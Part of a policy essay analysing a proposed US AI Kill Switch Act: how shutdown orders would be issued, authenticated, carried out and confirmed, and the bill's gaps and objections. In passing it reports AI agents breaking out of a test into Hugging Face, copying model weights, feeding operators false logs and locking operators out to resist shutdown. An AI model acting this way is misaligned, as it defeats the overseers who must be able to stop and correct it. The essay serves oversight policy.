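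That leaves the courts, which Colgan and colleagues consider the realistic route if private firms won't act. A judge could order the operator to shut the data centre down. American judges can issue temporary orders within a day in urgent enough cases, but in a day the agents could send the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example over a 10-gigabit link more than 50 times. If the order was to cut the grid connection, backup power would delay the shutdown further.

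Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. They are concerned with a moderately dangerous system in a known building, where officials would feel bound by the law. This seems the right case to worry about, since such a system is more likely and easier to stop. But the legal limits also give officials a reason to exaggerate the danger, because people will question their authority less if the emergency sounds worse.

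Nuclear regulators are in a much stronger position to order a shutdown. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner needed a licence to run the reactors, so the regulator knew whom to order and could hear objections after the shutdown. Nobody in the United States needs a comparable licence to run an AI model.

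### The export order of June 2026

The American government has already had one company's AI models shut down, using a law meant for something else. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were so good at hacking that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems". This apparently happened on 12 June, the date that PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* gives for the incident the bill's sponsors cited.

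Export law is an odd tool for a shutdown because it controls who may receive American goods and technology. But it also applies inside the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export. A company that can't reliably tell its foreign users from its American ones may have to cut everyone off to comply safely. The press release describes the systems as shut down, not as closed to foreigners.

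The case shows that the government can get a company to withdraw its leading models when the company cooperates and still controls them. It is some evidence against Vermeer's worry that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, because a legal order gives them one. The case didn't test physical switches, and the models did not resist the withdrawal in June.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would add

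The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would replace this improvisation with an explicit power. The Secretary of Homeland Security would hold it, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. In its draft of 13 July 2026, the bill deals with the five steps like this:

| Step | What the bill provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, then determines that a "covered incident" has occurred | How the Secretary finds out in time |
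| Order | The Secretary may order any proportionate action, from suspending one account to a full shutdown | When the order ends |
| Authenticate | Nothing | How the company knows the order is genuine |
| Act | The company carries out the order | What happens if someone else controls the hardware |
| Confirm | The company reports back, and the Secretary verifies by audit, telemetry, inspection or other forensic review | How soon |

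A company has to obey only if it offers others an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, and earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year. At the $3 an hour per accelerator assumed earlier, $100 million pays for about 96 days of the whole imagined data centre.

Both thresholds have gaps. If cloud prices fell to $2 an hour, a 100-day training run at that site would cost $69 million instead of $104 million, and the law would no longer cover it, even though the model would be just as dangerous. A newcomer's first model would be exempt for at least its first calendar year, because it would have earned nothing the year before. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could close such gaps.

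### What would count as an emergency

A covered incident can be any of four things:

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
2. Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
3. The system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

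The last is very broad because it requires no harm. A chatbot that had learned to flatter people to keep them talking might qualify. The main protection against absurd orders is that the action must be proportionate.

In another respect the trigger is narrow, because the incident must already have occurred. A news article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) describes a power over models that the government thinks pose an unacceptable risk, but the draft doesn't go that far. A model's hacking ability, however great, isn't a covered incident. The Secretary therefore probably couldn't have used the bill against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, even though the sponsors' press release presents the bill as an answer to that case.

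The bill might not cover the Hugging Face break-in either. It excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could rely on that phrase. Excluding only effects that stay inside the test would settle the question, so that lawyers wouldn't have to argue about it during an attack.

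The Secretary also has to know about an incident before ordering a shutdown. Companies would have 15 days to report one, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over three days. Fifteen days is reasonable for a written account, but companies would need to phone the Secretary within the hour for the emergency power to be useful.

### Who would have to act

The bill might not allow an effective shutdown order in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, in which a mid-sized firm's agent goes rogue in a rented part of a data centre. The firm probably earns less than $500 million from the agent, so the bill wouldn't cover the firm. The landlord's electrician can open the breakers, but the bill may not cover the landlord either, because it only rents out space and power. The model's developer may be covered but can't stop the agent.

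California's legislature addressed this gap in 2024 in SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed. It would have required operators of large computing clusters, as well as developers, to be able to promptly shut down the machines a customer was using. That requirement suits physical switches better because it puts the duty on whoever controls the power.

A company that defied an emergency order under the House bill would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing. The maximum for other violations is $2 million a day. Twenty million dollars a day is $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from its model would take in more than it paid in fines. Few companies would openly defy the government for that reason alone, but the penalty by itself wouldn't force the largest ones to stop.

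The Attorney General could also sue. The bill does not let officials open the breakers themselves, so the government would have to return to court to overcome a persistent refusal.

A company that thought an order was wrong would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to stay shut down while it waited. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. For the imagined data centre, a week's wait would cost about $7.3 million in lost rent. The bill offers no compensation and sets no expiry date for orders. A limit of a few days, renewable if the danger continued, would reduce the harm from a mistaken order without delaying a justified one.

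### Checking the order and the result

The night manager at the imagined data centre gets a call at 3 a.m. from someone who claims to work for Homeland Security and tells him to shut down 100 racks. He could needlessly cut off a customer by obeying a forged order, or let the attack continue while he checks a real one. AI agents that had got into the company's email could also send him a convincing message cancelling the order.

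The usual solution is to agree beforehand on how to verify an order, as nuclear forces do with launch orders. An official could sign each order with a secret key, as Petrie's authoriser signs licences, and include the date and time so that nobody could reuse an old one. A cheaper method is for the manager to call back on a number printed on a card by the desk. Neither would take more than a few minutes.

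How carefully the manager should check an order depends on what it would stop. On the earlier figures, stopping the agents' 100 racks to prevent a $1 billion attack pays off if the chance of a real attack exceeds about 0.03 per cent, so even if only one such order in 1,000 were genuine, he should stop the racks first and call back afterwards. He should call before obeying an order to shut the whole site, which would also stop the hospital's records. An order to restart needs the strictest check, because delay costs relatively little and a forged order could set the agents going again.

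A shutdown is easier to confirm with a physical switch than with a software stop. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the agent feeds the firm false logs, and telemetry from the same machines could also be false. An inspector can use a meter to confirm that no current is reaching a rack. She should measure at the rack, downstream of the site's backup power. After a software stop, the idle accelerators would still draw power, and she would have to rely on other software to know what they were doing.

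Neither method finds copies on other machines, a search that took OpenAI nine days on its own systems.

### A duty to have a switch, but no duty to test it

The bill does not call for a physical mechanism or set a schedule for tests or maintenance, though the department's rules could add all of these. Those rules would be due within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but the voluntary standards for shutting a system down would not be due until 180 days after. Companies might therefore have to build the switch before they saw the standards.

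One clause could discourage testing. Under it, a technical defect wouldn't count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tests its switch might never discover a defect, so the 30 days might never begin. If the switch had been broken for two years and then failed in an emergency, the company could repair it within a month and, on a literal reading, have broken no rule. Limiting this protection to defects found in scheduled tests would encourage testing instead.

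The bill would also exempt nonpublic information that companies submit to the department from freedom-of-information requests. That makes sense for the details of a broken switch, but the department should at least publish counts of broken switches once they are repaired, as the nuclear regulator does for reactor shutdowns.

Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The criticism is mostly fair for this bill, except that its verification provisions would require the Secretary to check that the company had obeyed.

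### Objections to a government off-switch

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The House bill settles the first question by naming the Secretary. The second is less clear, because "shut down such technology" could mean one product, one model or every version of it. The third objection is the strongest, because the definition of a loss-of-control scenario is so easy to meet.

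The Washington Examiner commentary *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked out its operators by changing the passwords on its own servers. The example counts against a stop command that needs a password, but not against a breaker that someone can open by hand.

The risk of misuse may be the most serious objection. An official could use the power to punish a company for its politics or to help a competitor. The Secretary would have to consult two other officials but wouldn't need their agreement, and all three serve the same president. The first appeal would go back to the Secretary. The bill does require a report to Congress on every order but sets no deadline for it.

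*The President and the Power Grid* describes a recent emergency order from the Energy Department to run the Campbell power plant in Michigan, even though state and federal regulators had already determined that the utility's customers and the grid didn't need it. People are now fighting in several forums over who should pay for running it. A mistaken or abusive AI shutdown could do more damage in much less time. Requiring a judge to confirm each order within, say, three days would help without delaying the start of a shutdown.

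The sponsors argue that someone must have the power to order a shutdown and that the present arrangement is worse. Representative Ted Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process", which the June export order lacked. Representative Nathaniel Moran responds to the worry about innovation by saying that AI should keep advancing while people keep the ability to control it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares the switch to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. But a driver controls the car's brakes, and many of the objections are about giving an outsider control of the switch.

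The press release cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, but those voters could still disagree about who should control it.

### Where the bill stood at the end of 2026

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and by late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists 11 cosponsors as of 5 October, two of them Republicans. Lieu wants the House to pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce the bill, but Lieu may then have a better chance of getting it passed. Broadband Breakfast reports that House Democrats, who will control the chamber from January, elected him to their fourth-highest post in November.

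A separate dispute may determine whether states can require more than Congress does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on overseeing advanced AI, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better and overriding only the weaker ones. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum, so that a state could require things his own bill leaves out, such as a manual breaker and a yearly test of it.
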